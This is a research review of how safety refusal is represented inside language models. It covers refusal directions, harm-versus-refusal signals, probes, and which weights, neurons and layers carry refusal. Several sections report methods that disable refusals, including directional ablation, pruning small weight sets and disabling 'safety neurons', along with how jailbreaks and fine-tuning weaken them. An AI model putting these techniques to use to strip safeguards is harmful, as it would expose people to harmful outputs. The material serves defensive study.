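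The directions for different categories differed clearly. Researchers often compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete questions had a similarity of only 0.13. Directions computed from different samples of prompts in the same category had similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99, so chance variation in the prompts doesn't explain the gap.

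Yet steering with these different directions had similar effects. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, the model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. These rates for Gemma show the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones:

| Direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| General safety | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 |
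| Treating the model as human | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Incomplete questions | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |

Some directions need more strength than others, but most change the two refusal rates in roughly the same way. For example, the "human" direction at strength 60 gives almost the same result as the "crime" direction at strength 30. Similar results at the highest strengths are weaker evidence, because any model that refuses everything has the same refusal rates. There are exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen, which left both refusal rates close to their unsteered level of 50 per cent.

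The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the "human" direction, all its refusals cited its limitations as an AI. The "incomplete" direction mostly made it reply that the request was unclear, and the "professional advice" direction made it cite safety or ethics.

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, added a harm direction to Gemma-2-9B on requests to reveal its system prompt, which it already refused. The model still refused in more than 80 per cent of cases, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. The test used only ten prompts.

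Refusal rates differed more between categories when directions were removed than when they were added. Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma and tested it on requests it had previously refused. It still refused 34 to 45 per cent of requests in the four categories that involved missing information or limits on the model's abilities, but at most 15 per cent in the other seven. At least some of the remaining refusals therefore depended on something other than the removed direction.

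The effect of removing a direction also depended heavily on how the researchers built it. They extracted two directions from different selections of prompts in the same safety dataset. On requests pooled from all 11 categories, removing one reversed 2 per cent of Gemma's refusals, while removing the other reversed 76 per cent. A failed removal may therefore be due more to the choice of prompts than to the model.

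### A shared core

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have such similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. The dictionaries for Gemma contain 16,384 latents per layer.

For each category, the researchers ranked latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Averaging the directions of the top ten was enough to steer the model towards refusal. At layer 20, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 latents. Other latents appeared in only a few rankings and matched particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers. The different refusal directions therefore seem to combine many of the same latents in different proportions. Steering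 with any of them would activate the shared latents, while the more specific ones would affect the wording.

The size of this core is uncertain. A list of 1,000 latents is long when only about 90 are typically active at once, and many lower-ranked latents may barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones. The latents' labels are also tentative. The researchers generated them with a language model, which linked one latent to missing attachments in some data and to malware in other data.

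Khindkar and Povarova found more separation between types of refusal. Removing 250 latents associated with harm from Gemma lowered its refusal of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent but did not affect its refusal to discuss its system prompt. Removing 250 latents associated with questions about the model itself lowered system prompt refusals to 35 per cent, while refusal of harmful requests stayed at 95 per cent. These tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and many of the lost system prompt refusals became evasive replies rather than answers. Even so, removing each set of latents mainly affected refusals in its own category, which a single shared mechanism would not explain.

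### Redundancy across layers

A refusal direction can be effective at many depths. A small replication posted on an online forum in 2026 tested this in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The author first took the direction from layer 12, which supplied the most effective one, and removed it at every layer. In a second test, the author instead removed each of the 32 layers' own difference-in-means direction at that layer, and a third test did the same but left layer 12 unchanged. The three interventions stopped 97, 97 and 98 per cent of refusals on 100 harmful requests, so intervening at layer 12 was unnecessary.

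The author concluded that no single layer was necessary, but the third test left out only layer 12. This was also a weak test, because the residual stream carries layer 12's output into layer 13. If the two layers have similar directions, removing the direction at layer 13 deletes much of the signal anyway. The result shows that the intervention can work without layer 12, but not that each layer can produce a refusal on its own.

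The best place to extract a direction also varies between models. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that it varies even between models trained with the same recipe. The paper compares 12 models, made by post-training three base models four times each with different random seeds. The best single combination of layer and token position gave a usable refusal direction in only five of them. But when the researchers chose the location separately for each model, removing the direction found there roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers in all 12.

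### One control, several mechanisms

The toy model can reproduce most of these results. Suppose its third entry tracks whether a request is impossible to fulfil, and an impossible but harmless request gives (1, 1, 5). The total is 7, so the model refuses. The direction for impossible requests is (0, 0, 5), at right angles to the harm direction (2, 2, 0). Adding either direction to the harmless activation (1, 1, 0) takes the total above 4 and causes a refusal. But removing the harm direction from the impossible request leaves (0, 0, 5), which totals 5, so the model still refuses.

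Adding any of the directions has the same effect because the model's refusal depends on the sum of the signals, but removing them has different effects because each kind of request relies on different signals. A single harm direction can also control all refusals of harmful requests, even though it combines two entries that separate parts of the network may have computed. Real models are far more complicated, and nobody has shown that they sum signals this way, but the example shows that the findings are compatible.

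Training may also change how many directions refusal depends on. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly removes refusal directions during training, so the model learns to refuse using other directions.

Many components can write along the same direction, so control by a single direction doesn't mean that only a few weights produce refusal. Arditi and colleagues reproduced directional ablation by changing weights, but they had to alter every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If 1,000 components each supplied a thousandth of the refusal signal, the signal would still lie along one direction, but disabling any one component would barely weaken it.

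## Does a model recognise harm in one place and decide to refuse in another?

Steering alone can't show whether the refusal direction represents refusing or the harmfulness that normally leads to it. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They concluded that the models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and a signal for refusing or answering a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template.

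### Two token positions

Both positions come after the whole request, so the activations at either can carry information about all of it. But when Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens between the two positions, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so it's hard to tell from most requests whether a position tracks harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests they answered and harmless requests they refused. They computed one average activation for harmful requests that a model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the mistakes were closer to.

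At the last token of the request, the model's representations of requests grouped by harmfulness, even for harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model went on to answer or refuse. Among nearby positions, only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harmfulness.

### The reply-inversion test

The grouping was only an observation, so the researchers also intervened on the models' activations. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token. In Llama 2, this direction was almost at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine similarity of about 0.1). But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two by plain steering.

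The reply-inversion test makes refusing a request and judging it harmful lead to different words. The researchers place the request inside a question, which asks whether the user's prompt could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In an ordinary conversation, a harmful request leads to a negative reply, but here it leads to an affirmative one. The researchers then steer the model along each direction and see whether the answer changes. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

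| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

Steering with the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer to match a changed judgement of harm. The cake example alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since the model would also answer "No" if the steering had no effect. The bomb example is stronger evidence because adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", whereas a vector that made requests register as more harmful would have reinforced "Certainly".

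The test is most convincing when combined with plain steering. The harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary conversations, so it can't just be a vector for "yes". The refusal direction can't just be a vector for "harmful", because it produces "No" when the correct answer for a harmful request is "Certainly".

### Does "No" count as a refusal?

When Zhao and colleagues presented the work on an online forum, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing, because a model that refused would have declined to judge the request at all. On this view, the test might even undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal, since the model mostly answered when the direction was added.

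The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the vector's effect, which is to make the model produce words with a negative meaning. The context determines which words, such as an apology in one conversation and "No" in another. They accepted that this may be shallower than what the reader meant by a true refusal. If the question didn't prescribe the two answers, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

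The objection casts more doubt on the name "refusal direction" than on the result. The two directions still have opposite effects on the same question, but the refusal direction may represent a negative reply rather than a decision not to help.

### Using the harm signal when refusal fails

If the harm signal is separate from refusal, it may remain when a model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

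Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 were both tested on requests that had already got past a model's refusals. When the requests used persuasion on Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 75 per cent of them and Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8 per cent. On other kinds of attack, Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better. It was also good at identifying harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. But it missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, so the harm signal may also be weaker in some successful attacks.

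Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset, to accept harmful requests. They found that the harm signal remained largely unchanged even though the models complied.

### What changes when fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The training data were ordinary instructions, code, school maths problems and medical questions. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

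The researchers trained probes for harmfulness on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. A newly trained probe would show only that the information was still present in some form. A frozen probe also tests whether the model still represents it in the same way. They measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

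retention = d′ after fine-tuning / d′ before fine-tuning

A retention of 1 means that the probe separates the two groups as well as before. The median results were:

| What the probe reads | Effect of fine-tuning on refusal | Retention at the end of the request | Retention at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmfulness | Little changed | 1.01 | 0.87 |
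| Length of the request | Weakened | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Length of the request | Little changed | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The harm signal at the end of the request stayed intact even in a model that answered 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the end of the template, however, the representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. The more a model's rate of harmful answers had risen, the less separation remained between the two at that position, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

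The same pattern appeared within single models. Position is measured on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the end of the template, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median position of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the ones it answered were still at 0.95.

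Request length served as a control because it is unrelated to harm. The probe for length also lost separation at the end of the template, so fine-tuning disturbs that position in general. But the harm signal tracked refusal much more closely than the length signal did. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less of the harm signal there than any version whose refusal was not weakened. The same was true of the length signal in only two models.

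Cao and colleagues do not draw causal conclusions from these probes. The shift at the end of the template may weaken refusal, or it may only occur alongside weaker refusal.

Training on reasoning data can have a similar effect. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that such training made two models less safe, but probes for harmful requests were about 98 per cent accurate both before and after it.

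### Harm or phrasing?

Much of this evidence depends on probes, which may detect phrasing rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful questions from one collection and harmless instructions from another. The probes were over 98 per cent accurate on new examples from the same collections, but identified between 0 and 43 per cent of the harmful requests in two other collections.

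The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled most of these harmless questions as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8 to 37 per cent. When the researchers also rephrased the questions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent in the models they tested. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to a language model's activations, did nearly as well as the probes on the original task.

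These results undermine near-perfect probe accuracy as evidence that models recognise harm, but they don't show that models fail to recognise it. A probe may rely on phrasing because phrasing is enough to separate its training examples, even if the activations also contain a better signal of harm.

Cao and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar collections of requests, and the results suggest that part of the signal generalises. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. At the end of the request in the original models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 on the familiar collections to between 0.83 and 0.96 on unfamiliar ones. For harmless requests written to look harmful, it was between 0.67 and 0.93. With the original cut-off between harmful and harmless, the probes detected only 27 to 51 per cent of the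 unfamiliar harmful requests. A fixed cut-off can therefore miss many harmful requests even when a probe still usually scores them above harmless ones.

Probes at the end of the template also wrongly flagged 47 to 83 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1 to 6 per cent for probes at the end of the request. Chat models tend to refuse such requests, so this fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the later position reflects refusal. After fine-tuning that weakened refusal, median retention on unfamiliar requests was 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 at the end of the template. The difference between the positions therefore holds on unfamiliar requests, but the harm signal is less stable than results on the familiar collections suggest.

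### Where recognition comes from

Base models have had no safety training, so testing them can show whether models recognise harm before that training. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that they do. They trained two simple classifiers on activations from base and chat models in five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Within a few layers, both classifiers separated harmful from ordinary requests with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and accuracy was about the same for base and chat models.

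Zhou and colleagues found a difference between chat and base models when they converted activations from the middle layers into words. In chat models, harmful requests produced words with negative associations and ordinary requests produced positive ones. Later layers turned these into the opening of a refusal or an answer. In base models, both kinds of request produced similar formatting words. The researchers concluded that models learn to distinguish harmful requests during pretraining, and that safety training connects this distinction to refusal.

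The phrasing problem applies to the first part of that conclusion. Zhou and colleagues took the harmful requests from existing safety datasets but had other language models write the ordinary ones, so the two sets may have differed in style. To check for this, they showed that the classifiers performed near chance before the first layer. But at that point the last position contains information only about the last token, so the check doesn't rule out clues from the rest of the sentence.

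Later comparisons support the second part more directly. Weng and colleagues found no systematic improvement in probe accuracy after post-training across their 18 pairs of models. But in all 18, the gap between how strongly the MLPs favoured refusal words for harmful and harmless requests widened. The increase remained when the researchers gave both versions of six models identical input, so in those models it did not depend on the different input formats that base and chat models normally receive.

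Some base models already refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a forum post, tested three on 100 such requests and found that they refused 48 per cent on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. Two of the three may have learned this from chatbot replies in their pretraining data. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was pretrained on data that predate ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests, though often by claiming that it did not understand or could not help. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to refuse as well as to recognise harm.

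Safety training seems to do more than strengthen this early form of refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) extracted refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training and found little similarity between them. Removing the chat model's own direction reduced its refusal of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent, whereas removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95 per cent. However, a direction for true and false statements worked almost equally well in both models. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* reports a more gradual change in the OLMo model family. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the chat model, and those from any stage of post-training had a much stronger one.

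A model can recognise harmful requests without refusing them. In Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model with little safety training, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.00, but the model rarely refused. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that amplifying the model's refusal direction never produced a refusal and made the output incoherent at high strengths.

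*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that safety training also changes how models encode harmfulness. Removing selected weights from safety-trained models reduced harmful output with much less damage to general knowledge than doing so in the pretrained versions. This is evidence about the weights that generate harmful content, which may differ from those that recognise a harmful request, so both accounts could be correct.

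### Recognising harm and answering anyway

A model can therefore recognise, in a limited sense, that a request is harmful and still comply. But some failures to refuse do begin with a failure to recognise harm. Weng and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt attack in three models. The most successful kind greatly weakened the harm signal, so there was less to trigger a refusal. Two others left more of the signal intact, but the models still showed little support for refusal words. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the harm signal stayed strong under some attacks but not others.

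The distinction affects what a repair should target. Teaching a model to recognise more kinds of harm won't help much if it already recognises them, and requests that never register as harmful will still get through if only refusal is strengthened. *HARC* (2026) therefore trains the two directions together, and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) applies the distinction to languages with little training data. Cao and colleagues say it is still an open question how the harm signal at the end of the request becomes the first word of a reply.

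## Which layers, neurons and attention heads carry refusal?

Finding a direction in activation space that can control refusal does not show which weights produce it, so several research groups have searched the weights themselves. They have traced refusal to a small set of weights spread across the whole network, attention in the early layers, a band of middle layers, and the MLPs. Their findings differ partly because they defined the parts they were looking for differently.

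### Subtracting ordinary ability

A model must understand a request for help with fraud, and know what fraud is, to refuse it. The weights that matter for refusal therefore include many that matter for almost everything else the model does. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to separate the weights specific to refusal from those with general uses in Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat.

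They scored each weight on two sets of examples: harmful requests paired with refusals, and ordinary instructions paired with answers. The score estimates how much the model's prediction of the reply would change without that weight:

importance = |weight × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the prediction error changes as the weight changes. The researchers took the weights that scored highest on refusals and discarded any that also scored highly on ordinary answers. For example, if weights 3, 17, 40, 58 and 91 score highest on refusals, and weights 3, 17, 22, 40 and 76 score highest on ordinary answers, only 58 and 91 remain.

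Setting fewer than 3 per cent of the weights to zero raised the share of harmful requests that drew no refusal phrase from 0 to over 90 per cent. The 7B model's average accuracy on six reading and reasoning tests stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent before. When the researchers instead removed the top-scoring weights for refusal, including those that also matter for other tasks, refusal also disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 35 per cent. They suggest that general damage to the model may explain the lost refusals in that case.

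Wei and colleagues repeated the search using units they call ranks. A weight matrix is a sum of these simpler pieces, each of which writes along a single direction. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5 per cent, had a similar effect if the removed ranks wrote at right angles to the ones that ordinary ability relied on most.

Three per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, and they are scattered across the model. Before subtracting, Wei and colleagues selected the same percentage of weights from every row of every matrix, so their method could not have traced refusal to a single layer. Their result shows that a model can lose its refusals when a small share of its weights is removed, but those weights need not be close together.

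The researchers found that the top 5 per cent of weights for refusal overlapped less with the top 5 per cent for ordinary ability in the MLPs than in attention. This suggests that the two functions are more separate in the MLPs, but it doesn't show that the MLPs contribute more to refusal.

### Single attention heads

Wei and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads. More than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95 per cent accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less than removing the isolated weights, for the same loss of ability. Accurate probes therefore did not identify the heads that refusal depends on.

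Other researchers have chosen heads by the effect of removing them. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhou and others in which ablating a single head made harmful answers 16 times as frequent. This multiple is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since rises from 1 to 16 per cent and from 5 to 80 per cent are both sixteenfold. But in a 2026 experiment, zeroing up to 20 identified heads changed at most one refusal per model. Backup heads could explain this result, but it still makes it hard to claim that a few heads carry refusal in general.

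### Rows and columns in the early layers

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for larger units. (They are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who distinguished harmfulness from refusal.) Unlike Wei and colleagues, who use "neuron" for a single weight, they use it for a whole row or column of a weight matrix. For each harmful request, they estimated how much removing each neuron would change the model's internal state. They kept the neurons that mattered for every harmful request in their collection.

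These safety neurons made up less than 1 per cent of the parameters. Disabling about 0.5 per cent of neurons had a large effect on the average rate of harmful answers across three tests, while disabling equally many random neurons had almost none:

| Model | Unaltered | Random neurons disabled | Safety neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 4% | 6% | 87% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruction | 19% | 22% | 83% |
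| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37% | 39% | 87% |

Average scores on tests of knowledge and school mathematics fell by only 1 to 3 points, so general damage is unlikely to explain the loss of refusal. The loss was also sudden. In Llama2-7B-Chat, harmful answers jumped once the researchers had disabled about 0.3 per cent of neurons, and the model had largely stopped refusing by 0.4 per cent. The remaining neurons can apparently sustain refusal until too few are left.

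In Llama2-7B-Chat, 77 per cent of the safety neurons were in attention modules, although the MLPs have about twice as many weights. One proposed explanation is that attention contributes more to understanding a request, while MLPs mainly retrieve knowledge, and recognising a threat mostly requires understanding.

However, the 77 per cent depends on how they scored the two parts. For MLP neurons, they calculated the change in the layer's output. For attention neurons, they approximated the change in how strongly tokens attend to one another. These scores are on different scales, so attention neurons can't be ranked neutrally against MLP neurons. When Li and colleagues re-tested the method, they used the settings in its published code, which keep the top 1,000 neurons in each of three attention matrices and the top 2,000 in each of two MLP matrices. With these fixed quotas, the split between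 attention and MLP neurons depends on how often the same neurons recur across requests, which may not match how much each contributes to refusal.

The claim about early layers is based on a separate test, in which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues disabled safety neurons cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Refusal had almost completely broken down after 10 layers in Llama2 and Mistral, and after 16 in Llama3. When they worked backwards from the last layer, refusal persisted until they had disabled nearly all the safety neurons.

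This shows that refusal needs the early safety neurons, but not that the early layers produce refusal on their own. If early layers encode a request and later layers convert signs of harm into a refusal, damaging the early neurons would also stop the later steps. Late neurons that the search didn't select could perform those steps.

### A band of middle layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) locates refusal in a small group of consecutive layers in the middle of the network. It first compares the model's activations for harmful and ordinary requests at each layer, and finds that they begin to diverge in the middle. It then identifies where the group begins and ends by scaling the weights of candidate layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests.

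Li and colleagues repeated both stages. The first gave consistent results across ten datasets. In the second, they used GPT-4 as a judge to count wrongly refused requests, but could not reproduce the original counts. Three different datasets also did not lead to a unique set of layers. There is therefore good evidence that harmful and ordinary requests become distinguishable in the middle layers, but only weak evidence that an exact band of layers controls refusal.

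The early neurons that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues identified may be close to a middle band of layers. The researchers had to disable neurons in the first 16 of Llama3-8B's 32 layers, which reach the model's midpoint.

### Neurons that change during safety training

Another way to search is to compare a model before and after safety training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They first trained each model to follow instructions, then trained it further on preferences for harmless replies. They ranked neurons, meaning single units inside an MLP, by how much their activations differed between the two versions when both processed the same replies.

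Chen and colleagues tested the top neurons by patching. As the less safe version of the model wrote a reply, they replaced these neurons' activations at every step with those the safety-trained version computed for the same text. They report that patching about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6 per cent of the total, brought the less safe version to over 90 per cent of the safety-trained version's safety performance. They measured safety with a separate model that scores how harmful a reply is, so the result covers safer answers as well as refusals.

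The recovery looks somewhat smaller when measured as a share of the gap between the two versions. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, patching closed the whole gap in Llama2, 97 per cent of it in Mistral and 81 per cent in Gemma. On HarmBench, another collection, it closed between 71 and 82 per cent. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer, instead of the safety neurons, had no effect.

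Chen and colleagues could not have found safety neurons in attention, because their training changed only the MLPs. It rescaled the neurons' activations and left the original weights intact. Ordinary safety training usually changes far more, and the researchers say they don't know how that would affect the result. The activations they copied from the safety-trained model also came from a complete run, so they could carry signals that arose in other neurons.

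The safety neurons do not look specialised for danger. The top ten that the paper lists for Llama2-7B are mostly in layers 26 to 30 of 32, and the tokens they promote include foods, conjunctions and closing brackets. When the researchers trained separate models for helpfulness, about 15,000 of the top helpfulness neurons were also top safety neurons. Copying the helpful model's activations at these shared neurons into the safety-trained model made its replies more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The same neurons therefore contribute to both behaviours, at different levels of activation.

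### Transplanting weights between twins

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) asked which weights are enough to add refusal to a model that lacks it. They took two pairs of models, each with an aligned and an unaligned model of the same architecture, and copied selected weights from the aligned model into the unaligned one.

One pair consists of the unaligned reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its aligned twin, RealSafe-R1-7B, which received safety training on about 15,000 examples. The other consists of the unaligned base model Llama-3.1-8B and an aligned twin derived from Llama's instruction-following version through safety tuning. The Qwen-based pair is the cleaner comparison because the Llama twins also differ in their general training as assistants.

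The researchers used three collections of harmful requests. From each, they kept up to 30 that the aligned twin refused and the unaligned twin answered, then read all the hybrids' replies themselves. Transplanting all the MLP weights restored many more refusals than transplanting all the attention weights:

| Pair | Weights transplanted | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | Attention | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
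| Qwen-based | MLP | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Llama-based | Attention | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama-based | MLP | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The smallest ratio is 2.7, for the Qwen-based pair on AdvBench. The MLP weights also caused over-refusal. In the Qwen-based pair, they made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the attention weights caused none.

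However, the MLP transplant replaces much more of the model than the attention transplant does. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP has about 176 million weights and attention has about 42 million, a ratio of roughly four to one. In the Qwen-based pair, the ratio is about seven to one. The MLP transplant could therefore restore more refusals even if the average MLP weight mattered no more than the average attention weight.

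Zong and colleagues also transplanted MLP weights in blocks of four layers, which allows a fairer comparison with attention. In the Qwen-based pair, one block has about as many weights as all the attention. Single blocks restored 1 to 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, 0 to 3 on SGXSTest and 4 to 10 on AdvBench. The attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10, which is within all three ranges. In the Llama-based pair, two blocks have about as many weights as all the attention. The best two blocks found in the researchers' search restored 4, 1 and 2 refusals, compared with 5, 0 and 0 for attention. The MLPs hold most of the transferable refusal, but they also hold most of the weights, and they have no clear advantage over attention at equal size.

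### How special are layers 8 to 11?

Zong and colleagues used the same four-layer blocks to search by depth. For each pair and each collection of requests, they started with the block that restored the most refusals, then repeatedly added whichever remaining block helped most. All six searches began with layers 8 to 11.

In four searches, layers 8 to 11 beat the next-best block by only one refusal. In the other two, they tied with other blocks on refusals, and the researchers broke the ties by counting safe answers that weren't explicit refusals. In the Llama-based pair, layers 8 to 11 alone restored just 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30. Chance alone is unlikely to have put the same block first every time, but the lead is too small to show that refusal is concentrated in those layers.

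The researchers repeated the tests on the Qwen-based pair with 100 harmful requests. Layers 8 to 11 again restored the most refusals (13), followed by layers 20 to 23 (11). The other five blocks restored between 4 and 8 each, and all seven together restored 61. When the researchers transplanted attention and MLP weights together, a set of five layers restored 8 refusals whether it came from the start, middle or end of the network. The first half of the network restored 24 and the second half 44. Most of the effect in this pair therefore comes from outside layers 8 to 11, and the second half of the network contributes more than the first.

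Adding aligned blocks sometimes lowered refusal. In the Qwen-based pair on TwinPrompt, the number of refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 when the last block was added to complete the MLP transplant. Five of the six searches included at least one such drop. Each block was trained alongside other aligned blocks, so in a hybrid it receives input unlike any it received in training, and its output could disrupt later layers.

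Chance could also produce drops of this size. The models chose their words partly at random, so the same hybrid could refuse a different number of requests on a second run. In the test with 100 requests, the last block reduced refusals only from 64 to 61, well within the range expected from chance. At the same step, refusals of harmless requests rose from 23 to 33 out of 100, so the last block did make that hybrid worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

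The evidence of interaction is firmer in the Llama-based pair. On TwinPrompt, its eight blocks restored 3 refusals in total when tested one at a time, but 21 when tested all together. On AdvBench the figures were 1 and 17. Refusal in this pair seems to need many layers at once, so a search that tests one block at a time will miss most of the effect.

### The case against a separate safety region

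All these searches assume there is something distinct to find. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on the changes that alignment makes to a model's weights. The change to a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and a few directions often account for much of it. Combinations of those directions form a subspace. If safety had a subspace of its own, changes within it would affect safe behaviour much more than general ability.

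According to Li and colleagues' account, Ponkshe and colleagues found no such difference. The subspaces that alignment created amplified safe behaviour and general usefulness equally, and harmful and ordinary requests activated overlapping regions. The researchers found no clear evidence of a subspace that governs safety alone. On this view, safety training adjusts the same parts of the model that make it useful, rather than adding a separate module that later training could avoid or an engineer could protect.

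The finding about activations is compatible with a refusal direction. Two requests in English share features such as grammar and vocabulary, so most of their activations will overlap even if they differ clearly along one direction. The result for weights is harder to reconcile with Wei and colleagues, who disabled refusal by removing a small set of ranks, with little loss of ability. But they searched for ranks at right angles to those that ordinary ability used most, and tried many settings to find the best separation. Such a search may be able to isolate a small part of the weights that affects refusal more than ability, even if the main changes from alignment affect both.

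Li and colleagues tested the idea of a safety region in another way. They argued that if a region is a real feature of the model, a search should find the same region whichever harmful requests it uses. They ran the methods of Wei and colleagues and of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues on ten datasets each, then measured how far the ten resulting regions overlapped:

overlap = parts found in all ten regions / parts found in at least one

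An overlap of 1 means all ten regions are identical. The measure is strict, since even with only two regions of 100 neurons each, 60 shared neurons give an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43.

For single weights, the overlap using the importance score described above was 0.28–0.46, and it fell to 0.15–0.26 after subtracting the parts that ordinary instructions also relied on. With an alternative score based on each layer's output, the same subtraction reduced the overlap from 0.55–0.72 to 0.25–0.37. For rows and columns, it reduced the overlap from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. Another method, for locating safety in small add-on matrices that researchers train on top of a model, gave an overlap of 0.01 in a Mistral model.

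Even an overlap of 0.2 reflects a substantial shared core, because ten random selections of 3 per cent of the weights would have almost nothing in common. But the edges of the region depend on the data. Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection and the other from the original study. In a test on rows and columns of Llama-3-8B, the overlap fell by 3.3 per cent when the last dataset added was the ninth from the collection, and by 23.7 per cent when it was the one from the original study.

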